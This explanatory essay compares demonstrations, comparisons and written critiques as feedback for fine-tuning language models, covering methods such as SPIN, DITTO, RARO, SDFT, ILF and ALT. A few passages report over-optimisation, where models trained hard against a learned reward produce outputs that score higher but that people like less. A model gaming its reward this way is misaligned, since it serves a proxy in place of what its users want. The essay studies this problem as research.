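*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derives the update above by maximising the probability of the demonstrations, which is also the aim of SFT. A model could pursue Maya's goal more reliably than she does, but this procedure doesn't necessarily train it to. If the reward reflects every difference between two sets of emails, training ends only when the model's drafts match Maya's, including the one in five that doesn't name the meeting. A cruder reward that measured only length and word order would allow the model to name the meeting every time, but also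 to name the wrong one.

Many different rewards can explain the same seven emails, so developers using inverse reinforcement learning have to make assumptions about what a reward looks like or how a demonstrator pursues it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, argue that the need for such assumptions has kept the method from wider use. The method can be useful even if the model doesn't outperform the demonstrator. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes work in which applying it to ordinary SFT data improved the model's performance while keeping its outputs varied.

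### SPIN and its ceiling

SPIN, one of the methods in DITTO's benchmark, is the simplest case for language models (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*). A model that has already had SFT writes a draft for each prompt, and a loss with the same form as DPO's trains a new version to prefer the demonstration to the draft. The new version writes the next drafts and becomes the next reference model, whereas DITTO keeps its reference model fixed.

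If training finds the best solution in each round, the model changes as follows:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × ( π_demo(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/λ)

Here π_demo is the demonstrator's distribution, and λ plays the same role as β in DPO. Suppose Maya wants to put the request first in every email but does so in only 80% of them, and the model initially does so in 10%. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 40% after one round, then to 62%, 72% and 76% over the next three, approaching 80% but never passing it.

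Training stops at 80% because the drafts and demonstrations then come from the same distribution. Given any two emails, each is equally likely to be the demonstration. If the model learns to prefer one of them, it will be right only half the time, and a wrong preference raises the loss more than an equally strong right one lowers it. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model doesn't change.

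Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a seven-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, using 50,000 prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two 1.0 together. Further SFT added less than one point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human demonstrations limits how well the method can do. In this experiment, OpenAI's models had written the demonstrations, so those models set the limit rather than people. SPIN has the same ideal solution as SFT, so its gains must come from getting closer to that solution.

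### What DITTO's lemma proves

Shaikh and colleagues claim that DITTO can go beyond the demonstrator, and support this with a lemma. It uses the RLHF objective, written here as J:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over texts drawn from p, and is zero only if p and q are the same. Let π* be the model that maximises J, π̂ the model that DITTO actually produces, and R_demo the average reward of the demonstrations. According to the lemma, π̂ has a higher average reward than the demonstrations if

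J(π*) − R_demo > β × KL(π̂ ‖ π*) − β × KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)

The left side measures how far the best achievable value of the objective exceeds the demonstrator's average reward. On the right, the first term is small if training came close to the best model, and the second is large if training moved far from the reference. The lemma therefore seems to imply that the trained model will do better than the demonstrator when a better model exists and training has gone most of the way towards it.

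But the condition is only another way of writing the conclusion. The proof uses the identity

J(π̂) = J(π*) − β × KL(π̂ ‖ π*)

Moving the KL terms to the left of the condition and applying this identity gives J(π̂) + β × KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) > R_demo. By the definition of J, the left side is the average reward of π̂. The lemma's condition is therefore equivalent to its conclusion that the model beats the demonstrator.

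A small example confirms this. Suppose there are only two possible emails, a short one with reward 1 and a long one with reward 0. The reference model writes the short one 10% of the time, β is 0.5, and the trained model writes the short one 60% of the time. Then J(π*) is 0.247 and the right side of the condition is −0.353, so the condition holds whenever R_demo is below 0.6. Since 0.6 is also the trained model's average reward, a developer would have to know whether the model does better than the demonstrator to check the condition.

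The lemma also conflicts with Shaikh and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrator earns the highest possible average reward. DITTO ranks the demonstrator's text above the drafts because of this assumption. If the assumption is true of Maya, the lemma's condition can never hold. DITTO can surpass her only if she is imperfect, and then some of its rankings may be wrong.

Despite the wrong labels, the model could still surpass her by learning from the correct ones that requests should come first, and applying this more consistently than she does. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), from which Shaikh and colleagues adapted the lemma, relies on this kind of extrapolation. Its method, D-REX, copies the demonstrator and adds increasing amounts of noise to the copy, which gives a ranking of behaviour from better to worse. The reward it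 learns from this ranking can favour behaviour better than the best example, and the paper reports performance well above the demonstrator's. DITTO's nearest equivalent is its pairs between rounds, which made little or no difference in the ablation.

DITTO's experiments can't show whether a model can do better than the person who demonstrated. In the benchmark, GPT-4 chose the output closer to the author's real text, so a model could at best match the author. In the user study, participants compared the models' emails with each other, but not with their own. A fair test would show Maya a new email of hers and one from the model, without saying which was which, and ask which she would rather send.

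### Learning the reasoning behind an answer

A demonstration usually shows the finished text but not the thinking behind it. A model that reasons before it answers can't easily learn that thinking through SFT, because many chains of reasoning could lead to the same answer. Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses inverse reinforcement learning so that the model can develop its own reasoning.

In RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic sees this answer next to the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Training rewards the critic for picking correctly and the policy for answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's. Both get a partial reward for a tie, which keeps training stable when the two answers are equally good.

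Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of maths problems. The last column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the larger model's poem to an expert's for the same prompt.

| Method | Countdown | DeepMath | Wins against expert poems |
|---|---|---|---|
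| No training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Three rounds of DPO, expert answer preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO does much better than SFT on all three tasks. On Countdown, the RARO model learned to try combinations of numbers, check them and backtrack, none of which the SFT model did. Its accuracy also rose with more thinking time, from 33% with 256 tokens to 61% with 4,096, while the SFT model stayed at 41%.

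Yet RARO doesn't surpass the people it learned from. It could have done so only on the poems, because the expert answers to the maths problems are already correct. GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the expert's only a quarter of the time. It judged literary quality and how well each poem followed the prompt, so the model could have beaten the experts on this test, unlike on DITTO's benchmark.

### A model that learns from its own prompt

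Shenfeld and colleagues' method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the fact that a model often does better with an example in its prompt. It doesn't involve building a reward model or critic. The same model is both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the request x and a demonstration c of a good response, while the student's contains only x. The student generates a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

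This amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

r(x, y, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

which is positive for text that becomes more likely once the model has seen the demonstration. Suppose the probability of opening with "Can" is 0.02 without Maya's email in the prompt and 0.30 with it. The reward for "Can" is log(0.30 / 0.02) = 2.7. If the probability of opening with "I" falls from 0.60 to 0.05, its reward is −2.5. The method assumes that the model's reaction to an example reflects what the demonstrator wanted.

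Shenfeld and colleagues checked this assumption on a task where Qwen2.5 7B had to choose the right software tool for a request. It was right 42% of the time without the demonstration and 100% with it. The demonstration contained the answer, so the perfect score isn't surprising. More usefully, they read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found sound reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

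SDFT did better than SFT in the main experiments. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, its accuracy on direct questions was 89% with SDFT and 80% with SFT. On questions that used the same facts indirectly, its accuracy was 98% with SDFT and 80% with SFT. SDFT also preserved more of the model's other abilities, which DITTO's personal models tended to lose.

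Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was trained with demonstrations that gave medical answers without any reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response length from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, while SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7% with an average of 4,180 tokens. The SFT model copied the demonstrations' brevity as well as their content, whereas the SDFT teacher used the content but kept its own way of reasoning.

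This suggests how SDFT might do better than Maya. A model that sees one of her emails and writes its own version may adopt her directness but still name the meeting, which she forgot to do. It may also restore the pleasantries she left out, and the method works poorly when the wanted behaviour is very different from what the model normally does. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test personal style or flawed demonstrations, and they list flawed demonstrations as future work.

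The teacher also has to be good at learning from examples. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion. SDFT took about four times as long to train. Some students also picked up phrases such as "Following the example", although their prompts contained no example. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this.

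### A better objective or better samples?

These methods change both the text the model learns from and the target it is trained towards, so it isn't obvious which change helps. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by keeping the teacher fixed. Training the student on the teacher's text beat ordinary SFT, so the teacher provided a better target than the raw demonstrations. Training the student on its own text with the same teacher did better still, and that further gain must come from the choice of samples.

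DITTO's ablation also suggests that sampling fresh drafts during training matters. When all the drafts were written at the start, DITTO did only about as well as SFT had in the main benchmark. The two sets of comparisons may not match exactly, but the comparison loss seems to add little when the drafts are out of date.

Fresh samples help only with a good signal about what is wrong with them. When Cai and colleagues stopped the critic from reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as SFT (35.7%), even though the model was still learning from its own answers. In the software experiment with expert corrections, training a 32-billion-parameter model on its own complete attempts made it much worse, even though the developers kept only attempts that passed the tests.

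Most of the gains over SFT therefore come from combining the model's own samples with a signal that detects their faults. This mainly helps the model get closer to the demonstrator. To do better than the demonstrator, the model needs a signal that favours text better than the demonstration, and a signal that only rewards resemblance to Maya's emails can't do that. In RARO's tests, the answer checker could identify a correct solution whether or not it resembled the expert's, and training with it gave the highest accuracy on both maths tasks. Emails have no such checker, but Maya can often recognise a better email than she would have written, and she can show this by choosing between two drafts.

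## How do demonstrations compare with ratings and rankings?

Maya can choose between two drafts without writing anything, but a developer learns only which one she prefers. Writing the email herself takes longer but gives the developer far more information. In OpenAI's experiments from 2020 to 2022, comparisons worked better than demonstrations, at least for models that had already learned from thousands of demonstrations. In a later test with a single user, DITTO did better with four demonstrations than ordinary DPO did with 500 comparisons. These findings are consistent because comparisons help most when the model already writes drafts worth choosing between.

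### What one label conveys, and what it costs

A comparison has two possible answers, so it can convey at most one bit of information. A score from 1 to 7 can convey up to log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits, and a ranking can convey more because several drafts can be put in many different orders. For a demonstration, the measure is how improbable the text was before the person wrote it:

information = −log₂ π(y | x)

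In the earlier example, the first three tokens of Maya's email had a joint probability of 0.001, so they conveyed about 10 bits of information. If the other 22 or so tokens were equally improbable on average, the whole email would convey about 83 bits.

| Label | Possible answers | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two drafts | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Ranking of four drafts | 24 | 4.6 bits |
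| Ranking of nine drafts | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |
| Maya's email | Any text | About 83 bits |

Real comparisons convey less than a full bit because people make mistakes and disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and two labellers agreed on the better one only 72% of the time. If every pair has one right answer and labellers err independently at the same rate, each is right about 83% of the time. A single choice then conveys about a third of a bit, so it would take more than 200 choices to convey as much information as Maya's email.

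However, most of those 83 bits are about this particular email, including the Q3 numbers and the meeting at 10, and reveal little about her taste. SFT trains the model on all of them equally. Stiennon and colleagues similarly complain that the SFT loss doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and picking a harmless synonym. A comparison provides very little information, but all of it is about which text is better.

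Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, measured how long demonstrations and comparisons took. OpenAI's labellers spent about 2.5 minutes reading a passage from a book, then 4 minutes writing a summary or 1.5 minutes comparing two. Because reading took up most of the time for a comparison, the researchers usually had labellers compare three summaries of the same passage with each other, which gave three comparisons per reading. This reduced the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison, while a demonstration took 6.5. The researchers also tried collecting several demonstrations per passage, but the summaries were too similar to be worth the effort.

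The amount of information in feedback is not all that matters. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, demonstrations did worse than comparisons, even though a demonstration took less than four times as long as a comparison and, by their estimate, may contain thousands of bits.

### OpenAI's experiments

Stiennon and colleagues began with about 123,000 Reddit posts whose authors had added short summaries. They used these summaries as demonstrations for SFT, then collected about 65,000 comparisons for RLHF. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on the demonstrations, the figure was 43%.

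This is an impressive result for comparisons, but it isn't a fair test of the two kinds of label. The demonstrations came from Reddit users writing for their own purposes, while the comparisons came from paid labellers whom the researchers had trained and monitored. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have needed labellers to spend a similar amount of time on good demonstrations, which the researchers couldn't afford. The models trained with comparisons also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of their advantage at 6.7 billion parameters.

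Demonstrations taken from existing text can be surprisingly bad. In a separate test on news articles, labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. The researchers examined the 20 cases with the largest gaps between the two and found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. The references were the news sites' "highlights", often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

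InstructGPT avoided part of this problem because the same team of contractors provided both the demonstrations and the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. Contractors ranked 4 to 9 outputs at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The largest model trained on both kinds of data beat the one trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. But it had also learned from much more human work, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't test how well a model would do if contractors had spent the extra work on more demonstrations instead.

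Wu and colleagues ran that test on short passages from the beginnings of books. The same trained labellers provided both the demonstrations and the comparisons. The researchers trained three six-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 on roughly 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then trained the first two versions further on about 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons respectively. The hours below are calculated from the average time per label.

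| Demonstrations already used | Adding more demonstrations | Adding comparisons instead | Which worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 (540 hours) | 5,000 (150 hours) | About equal |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (1,080 hours) | 10,000 (300 hours) | Comparisons |

At 5,000 demonstrations, the two kinds of label were equally useful, but comparisons took less than a third of the time. At 10,000, comparisons were still quicker to make and were also more useful per label. This is the best evidence for comparisons, although it comes from one task and one old model. It also applies only to adding labels after a model has learned from thousands of demonstrations. None of the three studies trained a model on comparisons alone.

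Wu and colleagues found that a reward model trained to predict scores from 1 to 7 was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons. Their labellers gave these scores while comparing summaries, which may have made the scores more consistent than scores given to one summary at a time.

Stiennon and colleagues' data suggest why a third of a bit about quality, from a comparison, can be more useful than a whole demonstrated summary. Once a model writes reasonably well, the probability of a text under the demonstrations may have little to do with its quality. A developer can use a model trained on demonstrations as a judge by treating the more probable of two summaries as the better one. When both summaries came from models trained with comparisons, this judge agreed with people no more often than a coin toss would, and using a larger model didn't reliably help. The reward models agreed with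 people 62% of the time.

Similarly, InstructGPT's SFT models began to do worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after one pass through the training demonstrations. But people liked the models' outputs more after further passes, so Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 passes.

OpenAI's results helped make comparisons the main form of human feedback. Meta's developers also moved their effort from demonstrations to comparisons while building Llama 2 in 2023.

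### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues found the opposite for a single user. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also chose the output they preferred in each of 500 pairs. The team used DITTO to train Mistral 7B on the demonstrations and DPO to train it on up to 500 of the comparisons, then compared the resulting models' outputs.

The result depended on which model wrote the pairs. With pairs written by the original Mistral, even 500 comparisons brought the model's performance no closer to DITTO's. Pairs written by a version of Mistral fine-tuned on the four demonstrations did help, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are at least ten times as efficient as comparisons for an individual.

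The evidence for that figure is weak. One of the paper's authors supplied all the data and made the choices with ideal demonstrations in mind. Each win rate comes from only 20 pairs of outputs, so two equally good models could easily score anywhere between 30% and 70% against each other. Counting labels also exaggerates the difference in effort. If a demonstration takes five minutes and a comparison takes 20 seconds, four demonstrations take 20 minutes and 500 comparisons take nearly three hours, a ratio of about 8 instead of 125.

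The version with fine-tuned Mistral also complicates the conclusion. It used the same four demonstrations as DITTO plus 500 comparisons, so it had more information about the user and still did worse. The kind of label can't explain that, and the training method is a more likely reason, since having the model write new drafts during training made a large difference in DITTO's ablation. A fairer test would have used a similar method for the comparisons, with the user judging new drafts after each round.

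### Why both results can be right

A comparison can only be informative about a difference between the two drafts. Suppose Maya wants emails without a greeting, and the model leaves out the greeting in a share p of its drafts. The chance that exactly one draft in a pair has no greeting is 2p(1 − p), so the number of useful pairs depends heavily on p:

| Drafts without a greeting | Pairs out of 500 that differ on the greeting |
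|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 30% | 210 |

With the original model, Maya could judge hundreds of pairs and have very few chances to show that she dislikes greetings. A few demonstrations might raise p to 30%, and nearly half of her comparisons would then be informative. This is probably why comparisons helped Shaikh and colleagues only after fine-tuning.

Choosing among drafts also limits how much a model can change in one round. Suppose Maya always picks the best of N drafts, and the model learns to produce each text as often as she would pick it. No text can become more than N times as likely, because it has only N chances to appear, so 64 drafts allow at most a 64-fold increase. In the earlier SFT example, training on Maya's email produced an increase that large for its first three tokens alone.

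Over many rounds, comparisons can take a model much further. A reward model can learn that shorter is better and give a high score to an email shorter than any Maya has seen. Reinforcement learning then makes such emails more common, and the next drafts come from the updated model. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model ended with a KL divergence of 14 from its supervised starting point, which means its typical summary was about a million times as likely as it had been at the start. Picking the best of 512 drafts gives a divergence of only 5.2.

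But this takes a reliable reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on about 65,000 comparisons. When they trained models harder to score well on an earlier reward model, the summaries first got better and then got worse, until the summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people liked less. A reward model based on 500 of Maya's choices would probably fail sooner.

The OpenAI and DITTO experiments therefore concern different stages of training. Wu and colleagues' labellers chose between summaries from a model that had already seen at least 5,000 demonstrations, and the researchers claim an advantage for comparisons only after the model reaches a certain quality. Shaikh and colleagues' user had given four demonstrations. The experiments also had different goals. A good summary of a novel is roughly the same for everyone, and a large model already produces some reasonable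 attempts, but it may almost never write an email in Maya's style.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The usual argument for comparisons is that people can recognise good work they couldn't produce. Maya might struggle to write a eulogy but could probably tell which of two was better. Stiennon and colleagues expect comparisons to be most useful for tasks like this, where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time.

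Learning from ratings or rankings may also require less data than learning from demonstrations, because a rule for scoring texts can be simpler than a rule for writing them. If Maya cares mainly about brevity and putting the request first, a developer could describe her taste with two weights and estimate them from a modest number of comparisons. The model could then generate many drafts and keep the high-scoring ones, which takes computing time instead of Maya's time.

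A separate reward model may not be what makes this possible. A reward model trained on Maya's choices contains no information about her beyond those choices, and DPO can train the language model on them directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) studies what reinforcement learning adds to fine-tuning, which is still a research question. One possible answer is that a simple scoring rule generalises better from a few comparisons than a whole language model does. If so, the advantage should shrink when the rule is as complicated as the writing itself, as it may be for someone's prose style.

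Judging also isn't always quicker than writing a demonstration. A person has to read a book before comparing summaries of it, and the reading took Wu and colleagues' labellers more than 12 hours on average. Writing a summary took just over one more hour, so judging two summaries instead of writing one would save at most about an hour out of 13.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting books into passages and having labellers judge summaries of each passage, but the labellers lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A labeller who had seen only the passage might well have accepted the mistake.

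Short emails raise the opposite problem. Maya's is two sentences long, and she could probably type it in less time than it takes her to read two four-paragraph drafts and decide which she dislikes less.

A reward model can also distort the judgments it learns from. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by editing them, then checked whether others preferred the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only about 65% of the time. A reward model with that bias would be poorly suited to someone who wants shorter emails.

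Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 would add roughly three. Maya couldn't provide that many, so a personal reward model has to learn mostly from other people's data.

### One person's taste from a few comparisons

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, describe a way to do this, which they call Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). They are not the group that developed RARO. MRM gives each user i a reward that combines a few shared scoring functions:

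rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ φ₂(x, y)

The functions φ₁ and φ₂ are the same for everyone, and only the two weights vary by user. All users start with the same weights, and the system then adjusts each user's weights with one step of training on that user's own comparisons.

Suppose that φ₁ rewards brevity and φ₂ warmth, and both weights start at 0.5. Maya prefers a short draft with scores of 2 and 0 to a warm one with scores of 0 and 2. At the starting weights both drafts have a reward of 1, so the system gives her choice a probability of 50%. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. The rewards become 1.4 and 0.6, and the predicted probability rises to σ(0.8) = 69%. In practice, training produces the two functions, and they may not correspond to anything as easy to name as warmth.

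As with LatentPersonal, training simulates this adjustment for many users. For each user, the system adjusts the weights using 10% of their comparisons and tests the result on the rest. It then changes the shared functions and starting weights so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. Users whose choices it predicted badly have more influence on these changes.

Cai, Li and colleagues tested MRM on PRISM conversations, about six per user, and on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choice. The results in both columns rely on information from the same pretrained reward model.

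| Data | One reward model for everyone | MRM |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training user | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 68.1% | 69.3% |

The gain is about one percentage point or less. A version of MRM built on a newer pretrained model reached 65.3% on PRISM and almost 70% on the Reddit data, but some of that improvement must come from the newer model. Several other methods for personalising rewards did no better than the single shared model on PRISM, which Cai, Li and colleagues attribute to the small number of comparisons per user.

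InstructGPT's reward models also predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. The small difference suggests that much of what the models learned from comparisons is shared between people. But all these contractors had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so their choices were probably more alike than those of ordinary users.

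Many of Maya's choices between drafts wouldn't reveal anything about her own taste either. If one draft gives the wrong day, she will reject it, as anyone would. To learn her taste, a developer would need pairs of competent drafts that differ in style. Her demonstrations have less of this problem because she makes stylistic choices in every sentence she writes.

MRM's tests also measure only how well it predicts choices. They don't show whether a model trained on the personal reward would write better emails for Maya, or how it would compare with a model trained on a few of her own emails.

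### Using both

InstructGPT and the book summaries both began with demonstrations and continued with comparisons, and the evidence supports that order. Developers can also include demonstrations in the comparisons. About 28,000 of Stiennon and colleagues' 65,000 comparisons were between a Reddit user's own summary and one written by a model. DITTO would have labelled the person's text as better every time, which would have been wrong in 61% of cases for the final 1.3-billion-parameter model. Always preferring the person's text is safer for Maya's emails, since she is both the writer and the judge, but she could check a few pairs to see how often it is wrong.

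Little direct evidence shows which mix of demonstrations and comparisons works best for one person. Metz and colleagues' 2025 experiments with several types of feedback used simulated agents instead of text, and OpenAI's experiments used thousands of labels for a common standard. DITTO's test had only one user and didn't include comparisons of DITTO's own drafts, which are probably the most useful to compare. A better experiment would have several people each spend half an hour writing emails, comparing drafts or doing both, then choose between the resulting models' emails without knowing which model wrote each.

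## How do demonstrations compare with written critiques and instructions?

Instead of writing the email herself, Maya could critique a draft ("Too long, and the request comes last") or give the model an instruction before it writes anything. Critiques and instructions can include her reasons, which her own email would leave out, but they don't show what the finished email should look like. In one experiment where the same people wrote both critiques and demonstrations, training on thousands of critiques worked at least as well as training on the demonstrations. Newer experiments mostly use language models in place of people. Their evidence that critiques work better than scores is clearer than their evidence that critiques work better than demonstrations.

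### Brevity or informality?

Maya's email to Tom is short and informal, and the model's four-paragraph draft was neither. Suppose the model now has to tell a client about a late delivery. If Maya cared only about brevity, the model should write two sentences, which could be formal, but if she cared only about informality, it could write a long, chatty email.

Suppose a developer considers three explanations equally likely: Maya wants brevity, informality or both. The two usually go together, so assume that someone who wants only one of them still produces the other 90% of the time. After one short, informal email, the probability that she wants both is

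1 / (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 36%

After seven such emails it is still only

1 / (1 + 2 × 0.9⁷) = 51%

More short, informal emails would only slowly show whether Maya wants brevity or informality. A short but formal email would show this at once, since she wouldn't have written it if she wanted informality. The critique "Too long" immediately shows that brevity matters, although Maya may want informality as well. But it doesn't show how short the email should be, or whether to cut the pleasantries or the reason for moving the meeting.

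A finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites Wittgenstein and Quine for this old philosophical version of the problem. People can still learn from examples if they and their teacher consider the same limited set of rules. A model interprets examples largely from what it has learned from other people's writing, so it may settle on what most people would mean by a short email, which may not be what Maya means.

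### Turning critiques into demonstrations

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, found a way to use critiques with ordinary SFT. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft, and a person writes a critique of it.
2. A model reads the request, the draft and the critique, and writes several revisions.
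3. A model picks the revision that best follows the critique.
4. SFT trains the original model to write the chosen revision when it sees only the request.

For the third step, the developer asks a model whether the revision incorporates the feedback and calculates

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The fourth step doesn't use the critique, so the trained model needs no critiques when people use it. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) presents this as an advantage of ILF for writing code. The first three steps produce a demonstration, but a model writes it instead of a person. If Maya's critique mentions only the length and the position of the request, the revision may still open with "I hope this message finds you well".

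Scheurer and colleagues tested ILF on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, one annotator chose between two summaries, described the most important fault of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on different sets of summaries and had people compare each resulting model's summaries with ones written by annotators.

| Texts used for fine-tuning | Share preferred to human summaries |
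|---|---|
| None (the model that wrote the drafts) | 22.5% |
| The uncorrected drafts | 27.3% |
| The annotators' own summaries | 28.9% |
| Revisions based on critiques (ILF) | 31.3% |

ILF's lead over the annotators' own summaries is only 2.4 points, and each figure has a standard error of 1.7, so chance could explain it. But ILF was ahead with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. With only 100 critiques, ILF did no better than fine-tuning on the uncorrected drafts.

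Surprisingly, ILF kept up even though the annotators' summaries were better than the revisions. The summaries avoided the fault named in the critique 74% of the time, while the chosen revisions fixed it 57% of the time and revisions written without seeing the critique fixed it 31% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the revisions are easier for a model to imitate, and the model did predict new revisions more accurately than new human summaries. Training on the revisions still moved the model further from its starting point than training on the human summaries did, although text that is easier to predict might be expected to change it less.

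A reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons, and used to pick the best of 64 drafts, did better than any of the fine-tuned models alone. Applying it to 64 drafts from the ILF model raised the win rate to 50.8%, about level with human summaries, so the three kinds of feedback can be combined. However, the experiment gave each method the same number of labels, so it doesn't show which method makes the best use of an annotator's time.

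### Putting the comment in the prompt

ALT keeps the comment instead of discarding it (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*). The model writes many outputs, each output y receives a comment f, and training minimises

−log π(y | x, f)

The model learns what kind of output goes with each comment, so bad outputs are useful too. The developer puts "Excellent" in front of a request to get a good summary. The model then writes new outputs under that label, and the cycle repeats.

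The comments that worked were short labels from a fixed list. In a test on reducing toxic language, each output received one of five labels, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", based on an automatic detector's score. The most toxic of 25 outputs scored 0.082 on average with ALT, which uses these worded labels, and 0.148 with Quark, an earlier method that marks the same five levels with new tokens. The words probably helped because the model had already learned what "nontoxic" means. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred ALT's output to that of a standard reinforcement learning method half the time, although ALT had used about a sixth as many training prompts.

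But "Excellent" is a rating expressed as a word. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained a model on free-form critiques written by GPT-3.5, the model's summaries did not improve. They suspect the critiques were too inconsistent, since some critiques of the same summary contradicted each other. GPT-3.5 worked better when it had to choose one of four fixed descriptions of a chatbot's answer, and training on those labels halved the share of harmful answers.

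Even consistent critiques would be awkward to use this way. A critique such as "Too long, and the request comes last" might appear only once in the training data, whereas "Excellent" appears thousands of times. The critique also describes an email Maya doesn't want, so she would have to invent the comment that a perfect email would receive. ILF avoids both problems by first using the critique to write a better email.

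### Teaching a grader with an expert's comments

A developer can also use critiques to train the model that judges the outputs. Reinforcement learning may need scores for 100,000 outputs or more, far more than an expert could read. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had a weaker model, the proxy, give most of the scores and used an expert's written assessments to improve its judgment.

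The expert was a language model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 assessed 1,000-word short stories by Qwen3-8B. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 assessed Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for experiments in AI alignment research. The expert wrote a detailed assessment of each output and gave it a score. The proxy started as a copy of the model being trained.

Training against the proxy for too long makes it misleading, a problem called over-optimisation that also affected the reward models in OpenAI's summary experiments. The remedy is to pause training, collect the expert's assessments of the latest outputs, update the proxy and continue. When the proxy learned from its prompt, Ye and Benton had the expert check 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals.

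They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that each method recovered:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Training with the expert scoring every output raised scores the most, by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans on a 100-point scale. An 80% share of the gain on stories is therefore about 31 points.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
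|---|---|---|
| Proxy without the expert's comments | 8% | 39% |
| Comments used to rewrite the writing prompt | 0% | 25% |
| Comments turned into a rubric for the proxy | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on comments, fewer samples | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on comments, more samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

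Fine-tuning the proxy worked well on both tasks. Rubrics helped with stories, but on research plans they did no better than the proxy without any comments. Adding complete assessments to the proxy's prompt as examples mostly didn't help, though giving it separate examples for each story topic also recovered about 35%.

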